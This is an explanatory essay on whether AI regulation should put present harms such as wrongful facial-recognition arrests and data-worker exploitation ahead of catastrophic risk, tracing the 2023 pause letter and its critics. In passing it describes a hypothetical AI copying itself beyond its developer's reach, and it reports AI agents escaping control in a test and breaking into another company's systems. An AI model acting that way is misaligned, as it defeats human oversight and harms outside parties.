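# Should AI regulation put transparency, accountability and exploitative labour before catastrophic risk?

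## How the dispute began and what its terms mean

AI regulation is the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some address harm that people already suffer, such as bias in hiring software or trauma among workers who clean up a chatbot's training data. Others aim to prevent disasters that have not happened, in which an AI system helps to kill a great many people or escapes human control. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over which kind of rule should come first. Legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so the order matters even to people who want both.

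### The letter and the reply

The dispute took its current form in late March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and published on the 28th. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. Work on existing systems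 could continue.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out the next morning that nobody had specified what "more powerful" meant, and that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute gave a partial answer two days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold.

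The first work in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of building ever larger language models. Its authors included Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. According to Kahn, the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru. Bender and Gebru did not welcome the citation, and they answered the letter with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, as reported in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing people meant only that they endorsed that particular sentence.

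The four published their reply on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after her time at Google. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Companies would have to make clear when text or images are machine-made, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. The four also wanted the people most affected by AI systems, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders, to have a say. They did not ask for a pause, and they rejected the idea of "powerful digital minds" behind the request for one.

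The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both wanted provenance and watermarking systems, which mark content so that people can tell whether a machine produced it; the four noted that they had proposed this in 2021. Both opposed leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", and the four also opposed leaving them to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. The institute's list of governance measures also included auditing, certification and liability for harm that AI causes, which cover much of what most people mean by accountability. The list included nothing about the working conditions of the people who make AI systems. Its one economic item, institutions to cope with "dramatic economic and political disruptions", seems meant for a society that AI has upset, and would do little for a contractor labelling data today.

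On the same day as the reply, the Future of Life Institute said it was also deeply concerned about present harms, including discrimination and damage to workers, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". It cited its support for the European Union's AI Act as evidence. Both sides, then, accepted that present harms are real. They disagreed about which problems deserve the first and most forceful intervention, and about whether talk of machine minds helps or hinders efforts to address the others.

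Not everyone who signed the letter shared the fears in it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed to slow a race between companies, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. The study was a student course paper that was not peer reviewed, and its sample was small and self-selected, so the proportions are unreliable. It is still a good reason not to treat the signatures as support for one theory of AI risk.

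### The extinction statement

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a second text, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

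The sentence contains no policy, so a person could sign it and favour a pause, a licensing system, more research money or nothing in particular, and could also want stronger labour law. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that governments should address the danger of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. Critics objected to the executives' signatures. On the day the statement was released, Bender said "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias. Her view has not softened. In May 2026, the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) relayed her remarks to the BBC that the companies' warnings obscure environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

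### How people make and use an AI model

Data workers, developers, deployers and affected people are involved at different stages of a model's development and use, so a rule that protects or binds one group may not cover the others.

A model like GPT-4 is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Google, gathers enormous amounts of text and images, mostly from the internet, and has the model guess missing pieces, such as the next word of a sentence. After each batch, a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guesses. After many rounds, the model can continue almost any text, including abuse and instructions for making bombs. The developer therefore pays people, often through contractors, to do data work, which means labelling material, comparing sample answers, and reading violent or sexual passages so that a filter can be trained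 to block them. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that these data workers rated highly.

The same model can then serve many purposes. Kahn's report mentions ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chat as products that ran on such models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in a product or a decision. Suppose a recruitment agency buys access to a model and has it rank job applications. The agency is the deployer, and the applicant at the bottom of the ranking is an affected person. She has no contract with the developer and may never learn that a model ranked her. An illustrator whose pictures went into the training data is also an affected person, even if she has never used the system. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT.

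Transparency here means a duty to disclose facts about an AI system. A developer might have to disclose its training data or test results, and an agency might have to tell an applicant that software ranked her. Accountability goes further by requiring an identifiable person or company to explain what the system did, and by giving someone else, usually a court or regulator, the power to make them pay or stop.

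### Present harm, catastrophic risk and existential risk

A present harm is damage that AI systems, or the companies making and using them, already do to identifiable people. DAIR's reply gives the example of workers who develop post-traumatic stress disorder while filtering the output of generative systems. In such cases, a court could question the employer.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, and legislators have had to choose how large. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion worth of damage to property. The incident must also involve one of the most capable models giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious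 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. For example, an incident in which such a model guides a small group through making a pathogen that kills several hundred people would clearly qualify. An analysis of an earlier draft for the California State Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 people, so legislators halved the number while the bill was in progress.

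The words "single incident" matter more than the number. A definition like this one sorts harms by suddenness and cause as well as size. Software that wrongly cut off welfare payments to a hundred thousand families, one at a time over three years, could do enormous damage in total and still fall outside the definition, because the harm would not happen all at once and because ranking or refusing claims is not among the listed acts.

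Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. An example would be an AI system that copies itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach and defeats every later attempt to direct or stop it. A system that escaped for a week and caused sixty deaths by disabling hospitals would be a catastrophe under California's definition, but not an existential one, because the loss of control was temporary. No one has observed a permanent loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capabilities that could undermine human control have improved in testing, but there is not yet enough evidence to determine whether they would lead to a loss of control.

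People on both sides use "extinction risk" and "catastrophic risk" interchangeably, which somewhat confuses the argument. The extinction statement was about the end of the human species, while the rule written by California's legislators starts at 51 casualties. Someone can consistently find extinction fanciful and still want California's rule.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

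Writers often describe one camp as caring about near-term AI and the other about long-term AI. Three years before the letter, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that these terms combine four separate questions: when the effects arrive, how far (if at all) AI must advance beyond today's systems to cause them, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers, and the answer to one does not determine the others.

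Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether algorithms already in use that treat some groups unjustly might have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, the problem is near-term because the capability already exists, and long-term because most of the damage would come much later. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher who objected to how the letter used her work, told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. On this view, present-day software could contribute to the most extreme outcomes by a route that is hard to predict. Neither label fits her, and she agreed with some of the letter even though it annoyed her.

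The labels also lead people to refute claims that their opponents never made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. He offered this as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now. In the debate over regulation, someone could likewise show that GPT-4 was not a "digital mind" without settling whether legislators should prepare for its successors. Evidence that those successors may be dangerous would still leave open what to do about the agency's rejected applicant.

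Anyone who looks for the most extreme possible harms will usually have to accept less certainty about them. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this trade-off is perhaps a central cause of the divide. They also find moral disagreements that no forecast would resolve, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim than future generations, and whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who puts the worst-off first may well choose to work on AI and social justice, whatever she believes about superhuman machines.

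Their subject was how researchers choose projects, and researchers can to some extent divide the work among themselves without conflict. Public bodies have less freedom to do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how the European Commission's AI Office and the national safety institutes must spread limited resources over several risks. Their priorities already differ. South Korea's institute counts loss of control within its mandate, while the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity.

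Three positions on regulation run through the dispute:

- The harm-first view is that regulation should be built around present harms and the companies responsible for them.
- The catastrophe-first view is that preventing catastrophic risk should be the first aim of AI regulation, whether through a pause like the one in the 2023 letter or through the stricter prohibitions that some of its supporters have since proposed.
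- The combined approach is that one body of rules can and should address both.

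## The case for putting present harms first

The harm-first view starts from a claim that few people dispute, that AI systems already hurt people. It ends with one that many do dispute, that legislators should deal with those injuries before anything else. In the reply that DAIR published in 2023, the steps from one to the other run roughly as follows:

1. AI systems already harm identifiable people, and there are records of the harm.
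2. The harm follows from decisions by people in companies, such as which data to take, whom to pay and when to release a product.
3. Talk of "powerful digital minds" attributes those decisions to machines, when responsibility belongs to the builders.
4. The people whom AI systems affect should have a say in how companies build and use them.
5. Legislators should therefore bind the companies now, with rules on transparency, accountability and labour.

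This argument supports regulating present harms, but it does not yet show that they should come first. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that preventing an engineered pandemic is more urgent. To justify putting present harms first, a harm-first writer has to add a claim about catastrophic risk, such as that it is imaginary or that nobody can measure it. Harm-first writers mostly agree on the five steps, but they differ quite a lot on which claim to add.

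### What the 2023 reply would require of companies

Apart from protection for workers, the four asked for labelling of machine-made media, disclosure of training data and model designs, and responsibility for outputs.

To meet the labelling demand, a company with an image generator would have to mark each picture it generates, preferably in a way that survives copying and cropping. A company with a chatbot on its help page would have to tell customers that they are not writing to a person. Generated text is harder to mark, because anyone can remove the mark by paraphrasing the text.

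To disclose its training data, a company would need to record its sources as it gathered them, since it is hard to work out afterwards where billions of documents came from. This could also help the company itself. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League to help people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination. She told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that when she took her audit results to well-known technology companies, she repeatedly found that they did not know the limitations of systems they had already deployed. Once the limitations are written down, she said, a company has to decide whether to release the system anyway or improve it.

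Responsibility for outputs would put the burden of making a tool safe on the companies that build and deploy it. A company would have to test the tool before release, give injured people somewhere to complain, and pay compensation or withdraw the product when it caused harm. How to divide blame between developer and deployer is a hard question of liability law. The four did not name a regulator, a penalty or the company size at which the duties would begin. That is reasonable in a reply of a few paragraphs, but someone else would have to turn the principles into a statute.

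The reply also leaves open how affected people would get their say. American civil-rights groups have since given one answer. At a convention in Washington in May 2026, described by Hendrix (2026) in *Newsletter*, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked whether the people get to decide "the shape of society". Princeton professor Ruha Benjamin told the audience to unlearn the "narrative of inevitability" around technology. Four months later the same coalition published *Our Tech, Our Future*, a set of essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues (2026) on hiring, the siting of data centres, immigration surveillance, voting, and why state law matters for holding technology companies to account. For these groups, having a say seems to mean ordinary democratic power, including the power to refuse a technology.

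### The objection to longtermism

The four also attacked longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now, because far more people could live then than are alive today. They called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of deployed systems. They described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, aligned with a vision in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were also struck that a footnote in the pause letter listed eugenics as "potentially catastrophic", although eugenics has been doing real harm since the 19th century.

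This worries people who care about present harms. Suppose ten trillion people might live in the future, and a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The programme would then be worth ten million lives, far more than any law on hiring software could save. A legislator who accepted such calculations would never regulate hiring software, because a tiny reduction in some remote risk would always take priority. The population and risk figures are both guesses, and no observation is likely to correct them soon, so they are a poor basis for policy.

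Still, the objection to longtermism removes only one argument for putting catastrophe first, because people can worry about catastrophe without being longtermists. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes his warning and rejects it. Anyone who believed Coxon would have reason enough to act for the eight billion people now alive, without counting future people. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries does not depend on a theory about future generations either.

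### Mistaken and discriminatory decisions

Some of the best-documented mistakes come from police use of facial recognition. The software compares a picture of a suspect, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of licence photographs and mugshots, and returns the closest matches. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a car park that turned out to be stolen. The software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match for the seller. Police arrested him even though he lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and his time cards showed that he had been at work during the sale. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house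 and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had decided the matter, because investigators had also shown a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. But a line-up is a weak check on a face match, as the American Civil Liberties Union explained in a lawsuit for another man, Robert Dillon. When the software picks out an innocent person because he looks like the culprit, officers place his photograph among pictures of people chosen to look like him rather than like the culprit. The witness will tend to choose him for the same resemblance, so the line-up largely repeats the software's match. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where someone had tried to lure a child. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that police arrested him at home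 in front of his wife, and that he had to pledge the title to his truck to get out on bond.

The case of Angela Lipps bears most directly on the second premise, that harm follows from human decisions. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, where, according to her complaint, she had never been. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the facial recognition match came from Clearview AI software and that state policy forbade officers to rely on such a match alone. According to a summary of the lawsuit in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News, police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

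If that allegation is right, two police departments received the same output and only one sought her arrest. The outcome depended on people, as the harm-first view predicts. However, the person who mattered most was a detective in Fargo, and rules for companies that build AI would not have applied to him. To prevent cases like this, a law would also have to bind the public bodies that use AI.

It is hard to say how common such arrests are. The ACLU knows of at least 15 since 2019, and Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police use of technology, counts at least 16. That is only about two a year. But a lawyer at the ACLU says that police sometimes deliberately leave AI out of their notes, and a defendant who never hears about the software cannot complain about it. The count is therefore a minimum. Without the total number of searches or arrests, nobody can use it to calculate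 an error rate or to tell whether the software misleads police more often than eyewitnesses do.

Existing law can apply to some of these cases. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a cheque fraud, to continue his suit against the detective. The ruling came two years after the arrest, and the suit is still undecided.

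When an agency applies software to everyone on a register, it can harm many more people. TIME recounts that the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. The same article mentions a health system meant to allocate care by need that discriminated against Black patients. One source of such bias is the data. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and is overwhelmingly Western and male.

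Cases in hiring, lending and tenant screening are hard even to find. The job applicant in the earlier example had no way to know that a model had ranked her, so she would not appear in anyone's statistics. When asked for better numbers, writers who put present harms first can fairly reply that companies hold the records and that disclosure rules would give outsiders access to them.

### Sexual imagery and chatbot-related injury

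Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender count deepfake pornography among AI's existing dangers in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in Scientific American in August 2023. The term covers sexual pictures of a real person made with an image generator, usually without her consent. They gave no figures, and reliable ones would be hard to collect because the victim may never see the pictures, people can share them privately, and a rise in reports could mean that more victims are coming forward. The case for acting therefore rests more on how badly each victim suffers than on a measured rate.

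Labelling a picture as synthetic protects viewers from deception but does little for the woman in it, who may be humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. Making companies responsible for what their systems produce would help her more, if it led them to block requests for such pictures.

Evidence on chatbots and suicide consists largely of individual cases. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, writes that chatbots have encouraged people to kill themselves, but does not say how many. He links to reports of lawsuits, including one over a teenager's death and one over the alleged role of Google's Gemini in a man's suicide. A record of the conversation can show what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it, which is harder to prove.

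In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom says that ChatGPT probably does sometimes encourage teenagers to kill themselves, but he thinks people should ask how AI compares with the alternatives, just as car buyers compare safety records rather than ask whether anyone has ever died in a Honda Civic. That comparison would have to include people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, and lawsuits never bring those cases to light. *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, published in *The Sociological Review*, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the social benefits of AI are still speculative but the harms are not, and that writers should stop mentioning the benefits merely for the sake of balance.

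Bloom's test seems the better one for deciding whether to ban a product, but it is less relevant to whether a company should have to fix a known defect. A car maker with an excellent safety record still has to replace faulty brakes, and Bloom says that developers should correct design flaws such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter users.

### Why first? Bender and Hanna, and Buolamwini

Hanna and Bender add a charge of bad science to the five steps. They want AI policy to rest on sound, relevant research, and they say that too much of what companies publish is "junk science", which nobody can reproduce and which companies shield with trade secrecy. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but no outsider could test this because OpenAI would not describe the data. People who warn of extinction then cite such claims as evidence that machines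 are becoming dangerous.

This is a strong argument for disclosure, and people who fear catastrophe could use it too, since they need to know which capabilities are real. It is a weaker reason to dismiss catastrophic risk, because a claim that nobody has been able to test may still be true. Hanna and Bender also argue from the technology itself. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy, and deny that the models understand or reason. In March 2026 Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, accused the pair of letting moral outrage colour their judgement of how useful AI is. Whoever is right, Hanna and Bender's list of present harms still stands, because people can object to what happened to Richardson without believing that facial-recognition software is clever.

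In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), a November interview, Bender said that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent. She also noted that companies chose to make chatbots say "I" and show the moving dots that normally mean another person is typing. These choices encourage users to imagine a mind, and companies could reverse them.

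Buolamwini's reasons depend less on what the machines can do. She calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded". Her examples in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023) include a patient left without care by a hospital's algorithm and a tenant shut out of housing by screening software. She borrows the idea of structural violence from the sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the ways institutions stop people from meeting their basic needs. In this sense, she writes, AI systems "can kill us slowly". She does not oppose preventing the creation of deadly AI, and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

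Buolamwini's legal proposals are also more specific than the 2023 reply. In TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* she called on Congress to pass a moratorium on facial recognition, and cited Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant. She told an audience at the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy that by 2020 every American company she had audited had stopped selling the technology to police. But in 2025 Clearview's software led police to Lipps. Public pressure had persuaded some suppliers to leave the market but not others, which is about the best argument the harm-first view has for a binding rule.

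Buolamwini's argument is weaker where she writes that existing systems "are more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". The fact that a harm has happened shows that it is possible, but not that it is larger than other harms. Suppose one machine is certain to kill ten people a year, and another has a one per cent chance each year of killing ten thousand. The second has no victims yet, but it would kill a hundred people a year on average, so a regulator would be wrong to wait for its first victims before acting.

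The usual answer is that nobody knows whether the one per cent figure is right. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, told readers to treat forecasts of extinction as "prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions. The Los Angeles Times quotes him with approval. He has a point, and a regulator should not treat "10 per cent" as a measurement. But a probability that nobody can measure may still be above zero, and Vermeer and his colleagues acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Buolamwini could use her own material to make a better reply, which is that slow harms to health, housing and work may add up to a very large total, and that many people underrate them because they don't arrive as a single disaster.

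### The restatements of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation put the dispute back on the front pages and brought several new versions of the harm-first view. Philip Ball, a science writer, argued in Prospect that the real counter-argument to the warnings concerns their framing and has little to do with probabilities. He wrote that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best, so they believe insiders too readily and put critics in a box for sceptics. He had gone further in September, claiming in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable as commentators. Perhaps it does, but the bias could run in either direction. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", but also points out that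 such warnings lead to calls for pauses and could hurt the companies' plans to sell shares. The warnings are therefore an odd form of marketing. Ball accepts that AI is dangerous, and thinks malicious users could disrupt the internet with it and perhaps even get help with bioweapons.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* starts with a grimmer problem, AI that does exactly what its users want. It cites reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used a tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and then bombed them at home with their families. This argument for putting present harms first does not depend on playing down AI's power. The essay describes AI as the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, and calls for nationalising the companies, creating an international system against proliferation, and punishing those who commit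 war crimes with AI. Some writers who put catastrophic risk first might well support the first two proposals.

Grossman is the most moderate of the three. He allows that existential risk "deserves some attention", but objects to fixating on it when governments already have proven methods for handling disruptive technology. He thinks the trouble often comes from people overrating AI. His worst example is an American strike in Iran that hit an elementary school and killed more than 100 children, which he blames on relying too heavily on AI to choose targets. He also cites testimony from Israeli officers who felt morally absolved of civilian deaths because the machine had made the choice. This is probably the most concrete support anyone has offered for the third premise, since believing that a machine decides seems to have changed how people behaved. And if AI did contribute to the strike on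 the school, a present harm has already exceeded California's death threshold for a catastrophe.

Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and wants governments to do "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". But that technology changes. In November 2025, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* sorted AI risks into observable and speculative ones in a table, and argued that regulators should turn to the first group. For misaligned superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people that pursues goals they do not share, he wrote "None observed". His sorting was less strict than it looks, because he listed more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as a current impact, although a job at risk is one that somebody expects to disappear.

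That is still true of superintelligence. But eight months later some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the company's control during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. The Nation had dismissed talk of a future apocalypse, but its *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* cited the episode as a reason to "regulate aggressively". A law that covered only the entries in El Louadi's observable column would not have applied to it.

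This problem affects the 2023 reply less than the table, because the four did not ask for a list of forbidden harms. If builders are responsible for whatever their systems do, OpenAI is responsible for the break-in, even though no legislator had thought of it. But a duty to pay afterwards deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and it helps only victims who live to claim. Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, does not take the predictions of extinction very seriously, but he remarks that people who shrug off doomsday will be "wrong exactly once". To prevent harms of that size, legislators would have to make companies act before anyone was hurt.

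## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who would put catastrophic risk first argue that a catastrophe could cause far greater losses than present harms do, and that those losses could be permanent, so there might be no second chance to prevent them. They also argue that laws take years to write, so legislators who wait for proof will act too late. A company that slows down on its own loses ground to its rivals, so they think the industry is unlikely to solve the problem unless it is forced to.

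The clearest difference between catastrophic risks and other AI harms is that regulators may not get a second attempt. Most safety rules come from accidents. Investigators study a crash, find the cause and change the checklist. Legislators can respond to wrongful arrests in the same way, although new rules do little for people the police have already jailed. If an engineered pathogen killed ten million people, new rules would come too late for all of them. After a permanent loss of human control, nobody would be able to apply what they had learned.

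The complaint about slow laws also comes from inside the industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He pointed out that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A statute that takes three years to draft, pass and enforce would govern systems its drafters had never seen. Laws on present harms are slow too, but a rule on data workers' pay would not go out of date so quickly.

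Competition is a reason to doubt AI companies' promises. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced his and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which listed earlier commitments from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Sanders's staff claimed that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That claim looked less fair by the end of November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But six weeks may be about as long as one company will wait while its rivals carry on.

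*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Bengio, Hinton and other researchers, is the best-known programme for this view. They asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers of the most capable systems to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable, and governments to be ready to license such systems or halt their development. Strict duties would take effect automatically if AI advanced rapidly, and relax if progress slowed. The researchers also showed concern for present harms by warning about social injustice, but the strongest powers they proposed would apply only to exceptionally capable systems, which excludes most hiring software and face matching.

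Compromises make it clearer what putting catastrophic risk first means. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) sees room for federal law to override state law on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, but not on the most capable models. Someone who put present harms first would be unlikely to offer that compromise.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

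In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price answered in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) with a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price thinks that people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof, even if they are experts, because wrongly dismissing the risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency room doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price argues that *Nature*'s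 editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as they sounded.

His historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. This suggests that an organisation can misjudge the risk of its own machine by a factor of a thousand.

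Price suggests airline safety, at about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. The comparison is shaky because nothing in AI corresponds to a flight. Still, the limit is not absurdly strict. If it meant a one-in-ten-million chance each year that everyone dies, it would still allow an average of 800 deaths a year in a population of eight billion.

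Price's rule is a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously, but not to put it first. He recommends dealing with short-term and long-term risks together, and calls the quarrel between the camps a "wholly unnecessary distraction". Writers who want to put catastrophe first have to compare its size with the size of other harms.

### How the ranking changes with the probability

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that AI causes a disaster that kills ten million people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that another AI system, perhaps faulty medical software, reliably kills 1,000 people a year. Both cases are invented. The table shows how the comparison changes if the probability of the disaster is a hundred times higher or lower.

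| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the known harm of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as large |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 times as large |
| 0.001% | 100 | One-tenth as large |

The ranking reverses at an annual probability of 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. Two careful people's estimates could easily differ by more than that, so they could use the same arithmetic to defend opposite priorities.

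At the 0.1 per cent annual chance in the middle row, the disaster has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of happening in a century. A regulator who worked to prevent it would very probably never see it, whether or not her rules had helped, so she would struggle to show a finance ministry what its money had achieved.

Even a legislator who trusted the 0.1 per cent figure would need to know how much of each harm a law would remove before deciding which to put first. If a law on medical software halved the known harm, it would save 500 lives a year. To match that, a law on frontier developers would have to cut the risk of disaster by a twentieth. If nobody knew how to do that, the software should come first, although it kills fewer people on average. The case for putting catastrophic risk first therefore depends on the claim that prevention works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026)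 says he believes that an extra year or two of research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He may be right, but this is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet.

### Acting on a probability that nobody can measure

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to the superintelligence ban, arguing that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). Harm-first writers often start from the same premise, although they want strict rules on today's products and he wants companies to keep advancing. The table strengthens his objection, because if the defensible figures run from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent, the choice of figure largely determines the policy.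 Many of the people who know enough to make that choice work for AI companies.

Advocates of precaution reply that when a loss would be severe and irreversible, lack of proof is not a good reason to delay protection. Price adds that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and contested expert estimates, and doing nothing is one of their options. This argument seems right, though limited. A legislator who declines to use any estimate of catastrophic risk, and therefore does nothing about it, is acting as though the risk were very low.

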